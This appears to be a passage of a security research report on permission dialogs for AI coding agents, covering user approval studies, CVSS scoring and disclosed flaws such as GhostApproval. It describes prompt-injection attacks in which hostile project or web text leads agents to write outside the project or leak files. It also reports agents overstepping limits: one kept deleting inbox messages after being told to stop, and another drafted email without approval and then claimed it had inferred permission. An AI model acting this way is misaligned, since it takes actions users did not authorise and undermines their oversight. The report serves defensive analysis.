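*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a failure of the second condition. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no code blocked the deletions.

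A program can also fail to enforce the approval setting a user selects. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it claimed it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that under this setting a language model sometimes decides whether to show the dialog, and that the user can prevent this only by blocking the tool. A draft does little harm, but the user can't tell which other actions Claude might take without asking. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that needed permission.

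Approving a plan doesn't meet the third condition for the steps within it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a user who sees only a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one step. She may approve "send the report to the team" without seeing that the agent has the wrong list of addresses.

The fourth condition can fail over time. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. Approving one deletion could therefore also allow later ones that the user never saw. An attacker may also make the dialog itself misleading, which raises separate questions about severity.

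### Lessons from browser warnings

Researchers studied how people respond to security dialogs long before AI assistants had approval dialogs. Web browsers warn users about sites suspected of fraud or of spreading malicious software. They also show an SSL warning when they can't verify a site's identity. Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignored both kinds of warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises several of these studies. In a 2006 experiment, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through an SSL warning without reading it, and only one could later recall what it said. In a 2009 experiment with 100 participants, 55% to 90% clicked through to a bank's website, depending on the browser.

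Akhawe and Felt then measured how people responded to 25,405,944 warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary use in May and June 2013. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about fraud and malicious software. For SSL warnings, the rate was 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

For the same kind of warning, Chrome let users proceed with one click, while Firefox required three. Firefox also remembered an exception permanently by default, but Chrome showed the warning again on each visit, so its users would more often have seen a warning they had already dismissed. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, but it does show that people aren't uniformly careless. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design can greatly affect what users do.

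They also found that users paid less attention when warnings were more frequent. This effect, usually called habituation, is the reason for the seventh condition. They found some evidence that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often, so developers' expertise may not protect them.

Users were least likely to click through the warnings that were nearly always right. Almost every warning about fraud or malicious software was correct, whereas SSL warnings often had a harmless cause, such as a badly configured site. An agent's approval requests are more like SSL warnings, because most are harmless and accepting one is nearly always the right choice.

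The older experiments also give reason for caution about newer ones. In a 2007 study, 53% of all participants clicked through an SSL warning, but only 36% of those using their own bank details did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

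According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% its engineers reported earlier. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests many users approve reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

An acceptance rate can't show whether users stop the dangerous requests. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, of which two are dangerous. One refuses both, along with 28 harmless commands that she doesn't want. The other accepts both dangerous requests and refuses 30 harmless ones. Each has accepted 97%, but only the second has let an attacker in. A reviewer who refused only the two dangerous requests would accept 99.8%.

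Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users are willing to refuse when they have an opinion about what the agent proposes. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger either.

### Experiments with planted requests

Researchers can measure how often people stop dangerous requests only if they know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

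Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The fall is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. If it didn't, testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the others. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since more than four in five testers accepted the command even early on.

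Anthropic published the result when it announced that a classifier would replace most of these prompts by default, so it had a commercial interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. If they behaved like participants in the browser experiments, real developers would refuse more often. But even at several times the testers' refusal rate, developers would still approve most dangerous commands.

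Yan got a much better result from people without a software background. In one part of the experiment, 34 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands, and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the participant had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and still allowed 94.1% of the actions their task required. They spent about 142 seconds in total, or roughly eight per decision.

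How often they approved an unrequested action varied widely:

| Unrequested action | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant might have been glad of the call to the airport even though she hadn't asked for it. The assistant also exceeded its task on its own, so no attacker was trying to make the request look routine.

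The refusal rates in the two experiments, 59.6% and 13.6%, are too far apart to average into one estimate of human vigilance. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and had reason to refuse more than a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers saw commands, with a single dangerous one among many harmless ones. Their situation is closer to that of a developer under attack.

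Fewer prompts alone didn't make Yan's participants more careful. In another group, a model handled eight routine actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. The session took about 11 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about fatigue over a working day.

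### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that checking everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

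How closely people check also depends on the request. About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. An attacker would therefore be more likely to get approval for a request that fits the task and appears only to read data than for one that appears to delete it.

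Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A harmful command may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for approving the command.

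Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. This casts doubt on user training as a remedy.

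All these answers are self-reported, and people tend to overestimate their own care. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects yet were highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. They were reviewing finished work rather than approving actions, but a user can misjudge a proposed command in the same way.

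### Ten chances to make one mistake

Even a careful user can approve a dangerous request if she sees enough of them. Suppose she refuses each one with probability 0.9. The probability that she accepts at least one of n requests is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19% for two requests and about 65% for ten.

| Probability of refusing each request | One request | Two requests | Ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
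| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 65% |
| 0.136, as in Anthropic's experiment | 86% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that her answer to one request doesn't affect her answer to the next. Fatigue would break this assumption and make the result worse. If her probability of refusing started at 0.9 and fell by 0.05 with each request, it would be 0.45 by the tenth, and the probability that she accepts at least one of the ten would be about 98%.

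Other departures from independence would help the user. After recognising one attack, she might stop the agent or read everything more closely. Users also differ. If nine in ten users refused every dangerous request and the tenth accepted them all, the average refusal rate would still be 0.9, but only 10% of users would ever accept one, no matter how many requests they saw.

The n in the formula counts only dangerous requests, so removing harmless prompts doesn't reduce it. Removing them helps only if users then read the remaining prompts more carefully. An agent that has taken in hostile instructions may respond to a refusal by proposing the same thing in another way, which gives the attacker another chance. To reduce n, a product has to make the refusal cover these later attempts too. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a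 whole approach. If the developer could forbid the agent to send a particular file anywhere, and code enforced the ban, she would need to make the right decision only once.

CVSS doesn't count the victim's actions, so a flaw that lets hostile text trigger a single approval request gets the same user interaction value as one that lets it trigger repeated requests until the user gives in.

### Two dialogs for the same action

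In the opening hypothetical, an agent reads hostile installation notes and proposes sending one of the developer's private files to an outside address. A vendor could ask for her approval in either of these ways.

| | Weak dialog | Strong dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Allow the agent to continue with setup?" | "Send salaries.xlsx to an address outside your company?" |
| Details | Hidden behind a link | The full file path, the destination, and a note that she can't recall the file once sent |
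| Frequency | Appears for every command, about 60 times a day | Appears only when data would leave for a new destination |
| Pressing Enter | Accepts | Refuses |
| After a refusal | The whole task stops | The agent continues without sending the file, and she can forbid further attempts |
| Scope of acceptance | All later setup commands | This file, to this address, once |

A developer who accepts the weak dialog has agreed to continue an installation, which she already wanted. The strong dialog gives her a reason to ask why installing software would involve her salary file. She can answer that even if she can't read the command, because she knows what she asked the agent to do.

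Some evidence supports the individual features. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line views of file changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Diffs may give developers something concrete to check, or careful developers may be more likely to read them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope, which would make requests rarer. But neither planted-request experiment compared two dialogs for the same dangerous command, so it is unknown how much a better dialog would raise the refusal rate.

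Under CVSS 4.0, accepting either dialog counts as Active user interaction, so the two flaws would get the same base score. OWASP's AIVSS could separate them because it lowers the score when a mitigation is shown to work. Given a refusal rate of 13.6%, an analyst would need evidence from the specific dialog before treating it as a strong mitigation.

### What a sandbox adds when the user is wrong

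A sandbox limits the damage after a mistaken approval. Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2025, applies its limits to the approved command and to any program the command starts. If the developer approves the command that sends her private file, the command may still fail because the attacker's server isn't on the list of permitted addresses.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict access to both the network and files. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any sensitive file it could read. Without file limits, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

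The sandbox also reduces the number of approval requests, since commands that stay inside it can run without approval. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84%, but Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated this. The figure doesn't show whether users were safer or read the remaining prompts more carefully. Those prompts should be more informative, though, because each concerns something outside the agreed limits.

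When a command tries to reach a new server, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. A user who has already approved the command therefore gets a second chance to stop it, this time by judging the destination. If the user refused each dialog with probability 0.9 and the two decisions were independent, both would be accepted only 1% of the time. But a user who is clicking through prompts will probably accept the second one too. An organisation that wants to limit which servers commands can reach, even when its employees make mistakes, has to fix the list of permitted servers in advance.

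According to Anthropic's documentation, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can still alter the project's own code or leak data through any network access the sandbox allows. The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in file tools or MCP servers, which run directly on the user's computer unless she isolates the whole program. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company revised its own designs after failures that included data leaking through permitted routes.

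A sandbox also doesn't check whether the user wants an action that its rules permit. It would let an agent delete a week's work inside the project folder or publish unfinished code to an approved site. Only someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do can object to these actions, so a sandbox complements an approval dialog but can't fully replace it.

### The case for asking

Approval dialogs provide some defence, even though the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment was low, because the attacker's request has to be shown to the person it would harm, who may refuse it. An attack like EchoLeak gives its target no chance to refuse, because no dialog appears before the data leaves.

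That risk grows with the number of people targeted. If an attacker targeted 1,000 developers and they behaved like Anthropic's testers, 136 would refuse, and any of them could report the attack. The other 864 would still be harmed, but the vendor would be more likely to learn of the attack early and could protect people the attacker hadn't yet reached.

Approvals can also leave a record of what the agent proposed, who accepted it and when. After an incident, the record helps an investigator work out whether the agent skipped a dialog or the user accepted one, which is the distinction GitHub's rule depends on. But only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

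Above all, the user knows what she meant, whereas software has to infer it from what she typed. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said he would probably decline a request that seemed unrelated to the task, and 67.3% of those surveyed were less likely to grant such a request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that handing the decision to a classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

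## What changes when the dialog does not show what will happen?

A user can refuse an action she doesn't want only if the dialog describes what the agent is about to do. If it doesn't, she has approved something other than what the agent does, which weakens both the case for holding her responsible and the case for rating the vulnerability as less severe.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A display mismatch can take three forms:

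- Wrong description: the dialog names the wrong target or leaves out part of the action. The developer agrees to change a settings file in her project, and the agent changes a file elsewhere on her computer.
- Later change: the dialog is accurate when she accepts it, but the thing she approved changes afterwards and her approval still applies. She allows a helper program to start, and a week later a different program starts under the same name.
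- Late question: the agent acts and then asks. She rejects an edit that the agent has already saved.

A bug can cause a mismatch between the dialog and what happens, even without an attacker. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) describes a bug in which a key press meant to close the comment field of a permission prompt instead approved the edit and all further edits for the rest of the session. The August 2026 release that fixed this bug also changed the dialog's wording and its "don't ask again" options to match the permission they grant.

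### The standard category, CWE-451

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, whereas a CVE number identifies one flaw in a particular product. MITRE's *CWE-451* covers user interfaces that do not properly represent critical information, which lets someone obscure or fake the information or its source.

The category dates from 2006, and most of MITRE's examples come from web browsers and chat programs, such as an address bar that shows the wrong site. It lists forms such as incorrect indicators, indicators that lag behind a change in the program, and long filenames that the display cuts short. In one example, which closely resembles the problem with coding agents, a permission dialog displayed the wrong filename, so a user could grant access to a file she hadn't meant to share.

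CWE-451 best fits a dialog that describes the action incorrectly. A dialog that asks about an edit too late may still describe it correctly, so a better match is CWE-356, a related MITRE category for products that take a potentially unsafe action without involving the user. When an approved program changes later, the original dialog was correct, and the mistake is in how the product stores the user's approval.

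In practice, searching for CWE-451 is a poor way to find such flaws. MITRE notes that misrepresentation often results from another weakness, and analysts tend to record that one instead. The search would miss the Cursor and Amazon flaws discussed below, because their official records list mistakes in checking where a file path really leads (CWE-59 and CWE-61). It would also miss an earlier Cursor flaw, which is recorded as command injection (CWE-78).

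### GhostApproval

The cloud security firm Wiz tested six coding agents in *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026. In its scenario, a developer downloads a hostile project and asks the agent to set it up. In the products that asked for approval first, the dialog named a file in the project, but the agent wrote to a file elsewhere on the computer. That change could give an attacker lasting control of the developer's machine.

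The severity labels in the table are Wiz's own.

| Product | What the user saw | Asked before writing? | Severity | Vendor's response by publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | No | High | Fixed; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Claude Code | A question about editing the project file | Yes | Disputed | Rejected as outside the threat model |
| Augment | No dialog and no Undo button | No | Critical | Acknowledged, no fix |
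| Cursor | A proposed change to the project file, with an Accept button | Yes, according to Wiz | Critical | Fixed; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog naming the project file | Yes | Critical | Fixed; CVE under consideration |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | No | Critical | Acknowledged, no fix |

Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes a flaw that turns approval prompts into a rubber stamp. This description fits only Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, where the user approved one action and the assistant performed another. The other three products wrote the file without any approval.

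Amazon Q and Windsurf both wrote edits before the user clicked anything. Amazon Q showed an Undo button, which correctly implies that the edit has happened. Windsurf's Accept and Reject buttons suggest that it hasn't, so a user who clicked Reject could believe that she had prevented the change. Rejecting the edit removes it but doesn't reverse anything the attacker did in the meantime.

Augment had no dialog to be wrong. It also read a file outside the project and displayed the credentials in it, again without asking.

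Wiz's severity labels don't match how much approval each attack needed. Wiz rates the attacks on Cursor and Antigravity Critical, although both needed a click, and the one on Amazon Q High, although it needed none. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research.

Wiz also found that a model sometimes identified the real target in its reasoning text while the dialog showed only the harmless name. The product therefore already had the information the user needed. Wiz attributes one sentence of reasoning to both Claude Code and Augment, which weakens the evidence slightly, but it also quotes a second sentence from Claude Code that identifies the real target. In any case, ordinary code can check where a path leads without the model.

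### The argument that the user consented

Wiz reported the problem to Anthropic on 14 February 2026, and Anthropic rejected the report the next day. In the reply Wiz quotes, Anthropic argues that the user must confirm that she trusts a folder before starting a session there, and that in Wiz's scenario she then confirms a permission prompt for the edit. Anthropic therefore considers an attack that requires both confirmations, in a folder with hostile contents, to be outside its threat model.

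The short reply leaves out several arguments for this position. As in the TrustFall dispute, someone who trusts a hostile project will probably run its code anyway, so correcting one misleading filename would not protect her. The user also chose the project and may know who wrote it, whereas Anthropic has never seen it. The dialog may also show her more than a filename. Cursor's dialog, for example, displayed the proposed change, and a developer who read it might have wondered why that text was in a settings file.

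On this view, Claude Code worked as promised because it asked the user twice and waited for both answers. If the answers were unwise, the user made an error of judgement, which the vendor can't fix with a patch.

### The argument that consent needs accurate information

Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information, and calls consent without it "substantively empty". The user agreed to an edit in her project, but the dialog didn't show the file that the agent actually changed, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

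Her earlier trust in the folder doesn't count as consent to this write, because she vouched for the contents of the project and the write landed outside it. Also, if trusting a folder covered every later edit, Claude Code would have no reason to ask about each one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder. A user who knows this and sees a question about a project file can reasonably conclude that the edit will stay inside the project.

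Vendors have accepted comparable reports, including some in which the user said yes:

- An installation dialog in Cursor left out part of the command it was about to run. NVD, the US vulnerability database, lists this as a "2-click" attack and describes a victim who examines the dialog before accepting. Cursor fixed the dialog.
- Amazon published CVE-2026-12957, a flaw in Amazon Q that let a project's settings run commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the user must first trust the project when prompted. According to The Hacker News (2026), the corrected version warns about untrusted MCP servers and lets the developer refuse them.
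- Anthropic itself accepted a 2025 report about a trust dialog that didn't properly explain what would follow.

Anthropic has also accepted flaws that involve the same weakness in handling file paths. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes one that let Claude Code write outside the project "without prompting the user for confirmation". OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) describes another that let it reach a file the user had explicitly told it not to access. Anthropic therefore treats the weakness as a vulnerability when Claude Code acts without asking the user or despite the user's refusal, but declined it when the user had accepted a prompt.

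Wiz overstates its support among vendors. It says most treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six had done so by publication. Amazon Q had written without asking the user anything, and the official Cursor record also describes a write without approval. Only Google's fix clearly concerns a dialog naming the wrong file. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, which makes that fix weaker evidence of independent agreement.

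Even so, Wiz has the better argument about whether a flaw existed. The need to trust a folder and click once more makes an attack harder, which is a reason for a lower severity rating. But a user who agrees to an action on one file hasn't agreed to an action on another. As in the TrustFall dispute, the point about running the project's code doesn't apply to a developer who is still deciding whether to run anything.

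### Which version displayed a warning?

On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic gave Wiz a different defence. It said that Claude Code's edit dialog had included a warning about such files since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Anthropic described the warning as proactive hardening after an internal review, and said that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

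Wiz lists a later release, version 2.1.42, as affected, and says that versions from 2.1.173 onwards check the real destination and warn the user before a write to a sensitive file. ITPro reports that the warning was added around the time Wiz revealed its findings, which conflicts with Anthropic's account.

Both companies could be right if the February warning didn't appear in the situation that Wiz tested. Anthropic continued to work on this part of the product, and the 2 June release added confirmation prompts before writes to several files that can run code when a terminal or build tool starts, according to ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.160*, a third-party summary. But Wiz's screenshots show a prompt that Wiz says concealed the target, and Anthropic didn't explain them in its statement. Repeating the test on version 2.1.42 would show what that version displayed.

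A user who accepted an edit after a clear warning would have given something close to informed consent, and Anthropic's rejection would be much easier to defend. But the rejection quoted by Wiz doesn't mention a warning. It rests on the user's trust and acceptance, and that reasoning would apply equally if the dialog had shown only the harmless filename.

### An approval that outlived what it approved

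An accurate dialog can still lead to harm if the approved program changes later, as a 2025 flaw in Cursor shows. Cursor asked the user before it first ran an MCP server configured in a project. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name, so someone with write access to a shared project could later change what ran under that name. The changed program then started whenever the victim opened the project.

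The server may have been harmless when the victim approved it. Even a perfect reading of the dialog would not have protected her, because the hostile version didn't exist yet. The trust dialogs in the previous sections raised a similar problem when one answer covered files added later. Here she had approved a particular program, so she had more reason to think her answer applied only to that program.

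The official scores do not count the earlier approval as user interaction. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-54136 (GCVE-0-2025-54136)*, an entry from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, gives GitHub's CVSS 3.1 score as 7.2, with user interaction set to None. Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) gives a score of 8.8, also with None. The two assessments differ only in the privileges the attacker needs, which GitHub set to High and the other assessment set to Low.

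Rating user interaction as None is defensible if the attacker takes over a server that the victim approved months ago, because the approval was in place before the attack began. If the attacker must first add a harmless server and wait for someone to accept it, the acceptance is a necessary step in the attack, so Required fits better and would lower the scores to 6.8 and 8.0. In either case, somebody has to open the project before the changed program runs, so under CVSS 4.0 Passive would describe the flaw more accurately than None.

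Cursor released a fix on 29 July 2025, thirteen days after receiving the report. According to Charikov and colleagues, any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. This ties the approval to the exact contents, but it also means more prompts about harmless updates. Showing only what had changed since the last approval would help users answer each prompt correctly in less time.

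### How a mismatch changes the classification

When the dialog is accurate, the developer sees that the agent is trying to change a sensitive file outside her project, and she consciously approves the change that does the harm. Her approval is the most deliberate of the five steps, and CVSS 4.0 counts it as Active interaction.

If the dialog names a harmless file instead, Passive is the better value, as it was for Claude Code's unclear trust dialog in 2025. The developer accepted a routine edit and could not have recognised it as part of an attack. In the five-step order, the flaw moves from the step of approving a command to the step of opening a project.

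The false dialog still gives the user a slightly better chance of stopping the attack than no dialog would. She might refuse the edit because she doesn't want that settings file changed, or because the proposed text looks odd. Wiz didn't measure how often users would refuse.

If the agent writes before it asks for approval, the attack doesn't need that approval. The only user interaction left to rate is whatever brought the hostile text to the agent. In Wiz's tests, the developer had opened the attacker's project, so that step again determines the rating. If the text instead arrives in a search result during other work, the attack requires only ordinary use.

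The following scores are for a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and full impact on the vulnerable system.

| Dialog | Most deliberate act needed | User interaction in 4.0 | Score in 4.0 | Score in 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, before the write | Approving the harmful change | Active | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Wrong file named, before the write | Opening the project | Passive | 8.7 | 8.8 |
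| After the write or absent, hostile project | Opening the project | Passive | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| After the write or absent, hostile text found during other work | Ordinary use | Passive, or None if ordinary use doesn't count | 8.7 or 9.3 | 8.8 or 9.8 |

A false dialog therefore raises the version 4.0 score by a tenth of a point and leaves the version 3.1 score unchanged. Neither version has a metric for whether the user was misled. The score in OWASP's AIVSS changes more, because a dialog that hides the target can't count as an effective mitigation. An analyst who had classed the dialog as a strong mitigation and now gave it no credit would raise the score by about 50%.

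As with skipped approvals, the larger effect may be on whether the vendor accepts the report at all.

### The score of CVE-2026-50549

The Cursor flaw in Wiz's study has two official scores, both of which set user interaction to None. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* shows a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 from GitHub. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* lists that score beside a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8, which AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-50549 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) attributes to NVD.

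A user interaction rating of None doesn't fit Wiz's account, in which the write happens after the user clicks Accept. The official record differs. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), Cursor checked whether a file was inside the project, but if the check itself failed, it went ahead "without approval". The attack, according to the record, needs "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt".

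That matches a separate Cato Networks report, *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), which calls two Cursor flaws, CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549, zero-click. The victim makes an innocuous request, and the agent picks up hostile text from a web search or a connected tool. "Zero-click" here covers attacks that need an ordinary request from the user, as it does for EchoLeak, which Ravia's team also found.

Cato reported its findings to Cursor on 19 February 2026, and Wiz reported its own eight days later. Cursor at first rejected Cato's report because Cursor's threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, then reopened it after Cato appealed to the security team. Both firms say CVE-2026-50549 identifies their finding, but the official record doesn't credit either.

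Cursor most likely traced both reports to the same faulty check and gave them one CVE. According to Cursor's documentation, the agent can edit ordinary project files without asking, so a write that Cursor wrongly treated as inside the project would have needed no approval. The accounts might then fit together if the Accept button in Wiz's test was a review step that the attack didn't depend on. However, Wiz states that the write happened when the user clicked the button.

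The 9.8 score therefore applies to the attack without approval. If the click that Wiz describes was necessary, the attack would score 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and about 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, both High. Even for Cato's version of the attack, rating User Interaction as None depends on not counting the benign prompt as interaction. Rating it as Passive would again give about 8.7.

The two firms also disagree about when the vulnerability was fixed. Ravia writes that Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, contained the fix, and that Cursor confirmed this on 1 June. Wiz dates the fix to 5 June. The official record lists only versions before 3.0 as affected, which supports Ravia's account if his release date is right.

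CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12958 (GCVE-0-2026-12958)* (2026) gives the Amazon Q flaw a score of 7.8 under CVSS 3.1, with user interaction Required, and 8.5 under CVSS 4.0, with user interaction Passive. Amazon counted opening a hostile project as interaction. The 7.8 is two points below Cursor's 9.8. Amazon's choice to score the attack as local accounts for 1.4 of those points, and the interaction value accounts for the other 0.6.

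Other flaws show the same inconsistency. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) describes a different Cursor flaw that let a hostile project run commands without dedicated approval. It scored 8.5 as a local attack with Passive interaction, like the Amazon Q attack. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) covers the Claude Code flaw that allowed writing outside the project without a prompt. It lists a score of 7.7 with Passive interaction under CVSS 4.0 and 10.0 with None under CVSS 3.1.

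None of these values records whether a dialog appeared or what it displayed. According to the official scores, the attack on Cursor needed less from the user than the attack on Amazon Q, but in Wiz's tests, Cursor waited for a click and Amazon Q did not.

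## How does the same finding change when approval is automatic?

GitHub's rule for Copilot distinguishes between actions the user approved and actions the agent took without asking for required approval. Automatic approval makes that distinction harder to draw, because permission comes from a setting, a list or a second model, and the agent does not have to ask at the time. An attacker can then use the same hostile text to steal the same file in two modes of one product, and the vendor may consider this a flaw in one mode and normal behaviour in the other.

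### Four ways to leave the person out

An allow list names actions that the agent may take without asking. Users write the rules themselves or create them by clicking "don't ask again" in a dialog. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands in June 2026. Many rules allow more than they appear to. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a whole programming-language interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any program.

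An auto-accept mode approves one kind of action for a whole session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's version lets the agent edit, create, move or delete files in the working folder without asking. Other commands still bring up a dialog. The mode also doesn't cover an edit that appears to stay in the folder but writes outside it, which was the problem in GhostApproval.

In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a classifier evaluates each action when the agent proposes it. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

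When software teams start agents from a build system, a service that tests and packages code whenever somebody proposes a change, nobody is present to approve the agent's actions. Claude Code shows no trust dialog in these unattended runs, according to Anthropic's security documentation. From version 2.1.302, these runs start in Manual mode unless the team chooses another mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the team has allowed it beforehand.

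### Whether the earlier choice counts as interaction

Read literally, the definition of user interaction includes a setting the developer changed in March that lets an attack through in September. But it would also include installing the product, which analysts don't count. A more workable test is when and why she made the choice:

- If the attacker has to persuade her to change the setting or add the rule, her act is interaction. It is Active, because she overrides a protection.
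- If she made the choice earlier for her own reasons, it is a precondition.
- If the setting is the product's default, she chose nothing, so it is neither. The same is true if the hostile text changes the setting, since the change is then part of the exploit.

The Attack Requirements metric in CVSS 4.0 records whether an attack depends on conditions in the target's deployment or operation that the attacker doesn't control. Its values are None and Present, and Present lowers the score. Two of the Claude Code flaws involving trust dialogs scored 7.7 instead of 8.7 for this reason.

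FIRST also tells analysts to score a flaw as though the system already had the configuration the attack needs. An analyst who follows this guidance leaves Attack Requirements at None and names the setting in the advisory. This is the better choice for approval settings because the customers who most need the score are those who use the setting. They already meet the condition, so lowering the score would understate their risk.

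| How approval happens | What the earlier choice is | Where CVSS 4.0 could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow list | Precondition, or interaction if the attack needs the user to add the rule | Attack Requirements, or Active user interaction in the second case |
| Auto-accept mode | Precondition | Attack Requirements |
| Classifier, on by default | Neither | Nowhere |
| Classifier, turned on by the user | Precondition | Attack Requirements |
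| Unattended run | Precondition, set by whoever configured the run | Attack Requirements, with user interaction set to None |

A third metric, Attack Complexity, matters for classifiers. In version 4.0, it measures what an attacker must do to get past defences built into the target. If an attack works only when the attacker deliberately evades the classifier, High is a reasonable value, no matter who turned the classifier on.

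When approval is automatic, the developer's other actions still count as user interaction. If she opens a stranger's project with an auto-accept mode running, user interaction is Passive because the attack depends on her opening it.

### Anthropic's rule for accepted edits

In auto-accept mode, Claude Code can change every file in the working folder, and other software on the computer may then run some of those files. Under Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026, this is the responsibility of "the user that enables auto-accept-edits mode" and not a vulnerability in Claude Code.

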